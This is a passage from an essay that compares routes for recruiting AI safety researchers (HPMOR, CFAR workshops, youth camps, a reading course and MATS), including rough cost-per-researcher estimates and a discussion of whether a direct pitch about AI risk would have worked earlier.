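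The book makes its case directly, but it is meant mainly to get voters and governments to act, not to recruit researchers, so its sales can't show whether a direct pitch brings people into research. It also had some help from the older method, since Gretta used her interview about HPMOR to ask the novel's fans to order the book.

### Programmes that start with AI safety

In late 2020 the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge, England, was a group that met to discuss a paper or blog post. Newcomers often left because they lacked the background, and people who had it learned little. The AI researcher Richard Ngo offered to put together a syllabus. Effective Altruism Cambridge tried it on ten leaders of local groups in early 2021, and that summer ran it online for 168 people from around the world.

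For seven weeks, participants met in groups of about five. Each week they did roughly two hours of reading and then discussed it with a facilitator for an hour and a half. They could then spend another four weeks on a project. About 120 people attended at least three quarters of the discussions, and 83 filled in the final survey. On average, respondents thought the course had made them 10% more likely to pursue a career in AI safety.

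If that means ten percentage points, it adds up to about eight extra careers among the 83. The real number is probably lower, because people who had lost interest were unlikely to fill in the form, and ticking a higher number is much easier than changing jobs. But the course was cheap. The organisers offered facilitators £800 each for the following round. At that rate, the summer's 28 facilitators would have cost £22,400, or £11,200 per extra career if the course led to only two.

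MATS began in late 2021. Its fellows spend 12 weeks in Berkeley or London doing research with an experienced mentor. MATS pays them $1,250 a week, houses and feeds them, and provides $2,000 a week for computing. They can then apply to continue for another six to twelve months. MATS has trained more than 527 people and says that 80% of its alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security.

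### Eighty per cent against two per cent

About 2% of CFAR's alumni were AI safety researchers in mid-2017, and the share for MATS is about forty times as high. A large gap is unsurprising because MATS trains people specifically for AI safety work, while CFAR's workshops had a broader audience.

Most people who apply to MATS have already chosen the field. Robert Krzyzanowski, an alumnus, arrived with a strong interest in alignment but few of the necessary skills and little idea how to start. Thomas Larsen, another alumnus, would otherwise have studied it alone, and estimates that he learned more than three times as fast at MATS. The program helped them a lot, but neither needed persuading that AI was dangerous. CFAR's ordinary workshops accepted people who had never thought about the subject.

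MATS can also choose from many applicants. Transformer reports in *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that applications rose about twentyfold in three years and that getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. People who can get in would often have found another way into the field. MATS fellows also have more jobs open to them afterwards. Those who finished in 2025 entered a field with about 1,100 full-time posts, whereas someone persuaded by HPMOR in 2011 could hope for a job at one of two small institutes, and the one in California had no money for a full research team.

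Meanwhile, AI has come to get much more news coverage. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, told Transformer that safety is a "super, super hot topic" in academic computer science. A programme that opened in 2022 would have had more applicants each year even if it had done no recruiting.

A fairer comparison would apply the same discount to every route. The earlier estimates for HPMOR, CFAR and the camps assumed that seven to nine of every ten researchers who credited a channel would be in the field without it. Under the same assumption, between 56% and 72% of MATS fellows would be working in the field without the program.

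| Route | In the field and influenced by it | Extra researchers | Rough cost | Cost per extra researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPMOR | 25–60 | 3–18 | $250,000 | $14,000–$83,000 |
| CFAR, to mid-2017 | 15–20 | 1.5–6 | $4.1 million | $0.7–2.7 million |
| SPARC and ESPR | 5–25 | 1–8 | $7.4 million | $0.9–7.4 million |
| MATS | about 420 | 42–126 | $20.6 million | $160,000–$490,000 |

The cost of HPMOR is based on the assumptions that it took half of Yudkowsky's time for five years and that his time was worth $100,000 a year. CFAR's cost is four and a half years of spending at its 2015 rate. The camps' cost is the total of Open Philanthropy's grants to them. MATS's cost is its current stipend and computing budget per fellow for 12 weeks, multiplied by 527 fellows.

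These costs are approximate. MATS also pays for housing, meals, offices and staff, so its true cost could easily be double. CFAR's guests paid a good part of its costs, and most of what it taught them had nothing to do with AI. Many of the teenagers who attended ESPR are still too young to have research jobs. Even so, MATS probably produces extra researchers more cheaply than the early workshops or the camps did, and it certainly produces more of them.

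HPMOR appears to be by far the most cost-effective, but paying another writer $250,000 would not produce the same result, because very few fan novels reach 100,000 readers. A fair estimate of cost-effectiveness would include the ones that don't. MATS, by contrast, can grow by finding more mentors and renting more rooms.

The indirect channels had a large advantage in timing because they brought people in when the field was small. One extra researcher added about 3% to a field of 30 people in 2015, but only about 0.1% in 2025. The early recruits also did different work. MIRI wanted mathematicians for theoretical problems such as logical induction, and found several of them through CFAR's workshops and summer programme. MATS mostly trains people to run experiments on existing models, though it also has tracks in theory, policy and security. This difference probably has more to do with when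 people were recruited than how. There were no large language models to experiment on in 2013, and by 2022 they were too important for a direct programme to ignore.

### Who built the direct route

Several people behind the direct programmes had come through the older channels. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, and Neel Nanda both read HPMOR at school. Nanda also went to ESPR, helped with the summer 2021 reading course and has mentored at MATS. One of his MATS fellows, Joseph Bloom, now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute. Ngo may be another example. A commenter on *What's going on at CFAR?* whom Salamon addresses as Richard attended a MIRI and CFAR workshop in 2018. If this was Ngo, the workshop was probably open about AI.

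The longest chain begins with Benya Fallenstein. A CFAR workshop in 2013 helped her decide to join MIRI, and Nate Soares followed her there a year later. Soares mentored Larsen at MATS in early 2023. Larsen then worked at MIRI and founded an advocacy organisation. Larsen now does research at the AI Futures Project and helps the Long-Term Future Fund choose its grants.

It would be silly to call Larsen a CFAR recruit. If each of the three steps, from the workshop to Fallenstein, from her to Soares and from him to Larsen, depended on the previous one with a weight of 0.3, CFAR's share of Larsen would be

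0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

or less than 3% of a researcher. But a person who goes on to teach or hire stands at the start of many such chains. Evan Hubinger was a researcher at MIRI when he began mentoring at MATS, and he taught four of the thirteen alumni whose testimonials MATS prints. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, says Apollo Research, the company he runs, "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". CFAR had helped to staff the institute that employed Hubinger, so it deserves some small part of the credit for Apollo too.

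CFAR also housed the team that revived LessWrong and started the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss technical work. That team, now Lightcone Infrastructure, later became a separate nonprofit. Hobbhahn published his early MATS research on LessWrong, so even people who entered by a direct route were using a forum that Yudkowsky had opened to teach rationality and that CFAR had helped to revive.

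The older channels contributed less of the money. Some managers of the Long-Term Future Fund had come through HPMOR, but the fund is small. Holden Karnofsky, who went on to lead Open Philanthropy, had heard the case for AI risk directly from the institute's staff and spent years disagreeing with parts of it. The reading course came out of an effective altruism group. Without HPMOR and CFAR, the direct programmes would have had fewer mentors and probably a worse place to publish, but they would still have had rich supporters and willing students.

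### Whether a plain pitch would have worked

The best argument for teaching rationality first is that pitching AI risk directly had already failed. Yudkowsky spent years trying it before he started the Sequences. Salamon remembers people for whom AI risk "somehow couldn't register", however she explained it. The case for AI risk then depended entirely on an argument about machines that didn't exist, and a community that enjoyed strange arguments was one of the few groups willing to consider it.

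In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Gabriel Alfour (2026) of the campaign group ControlAI favours telling people directly about the dangers of AI. His simple method is to get people's attention, with advertisements for the public and cold emails for politicians, and then give them the information. Some people advised ControlAI to talk about present-day problems instead, but it ignored them and briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year. So far 112 have supported its campaign, in which it talks openly about extinction and superintelligence.

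This is an impressive result, but it doesn't show that the same emails would have worked in 2009. The lawmakers had all lived through the arrival of ChatGPT. They also gave only their support, which is a much smaller commitment than a career.

Older examples are more useful. Jaan Tallinn became a donor after a few days of looking for a rebuttal, without taking a course in reasoning. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made the argument openly in 2014. It reached many people who had never heard of the Sequences, and it was Hobbhahn's starting point. Its readers could rely on the judgment of an Oxford philosopher, and they could see that machine learning was improving quickly.

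This suggests that strangers in 2009 may have needed a reason to trust the speaker more than they needed training in how to think. Karnofsky reasoned carefully, and he hesitated partly because the people best placed to judge the institute's arguments mostly ignored them. If so, Yudkowsky might have done better to spend those years persuading a few respected computer scientists. But the Puerto Rico conference that did much to win such people over relied on volunteers from the rationalist house in Boston, so the community he gathered helped make the direct pitch for AI safety respectable.

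The direct programmes have replaced the indirect route less completely than it seems. Many people come to university groups, 80,000 Hours and effective altruism conferences, the leading influences in the 2023 survey, because they want to do good, and they hear about AI later, as Kidd did. By the time they apply to MATS, they look like direct recruits. Effective altruism took over much of the recruiting that the Sequences and CFAR once did, and it brought in more people without first teaching them reasoning methods such as Bayes's rule.

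Gathering people into a community also arouses distrust that a plain course mostly avoids. Saphra compared this distrust to "the kind of suspicion you have about someone who's trying to recruit you" to a religion. Academics who feel this way may read a paper on AI safety but are unlikely to spend four days at a retreat with strangers who want to change how they think.

In 2015, the organisers of the first MIRI Summer Fellows Program said they couldn't have planned it a year earlier. If they were right, the indirect approach stopped being necessary around 2014 or 2015. That would mean an AI label would have kept most of the right people away for only about the first two years of CFAR's workshops, and for closer to five years of HPMOR, which began in 2010.
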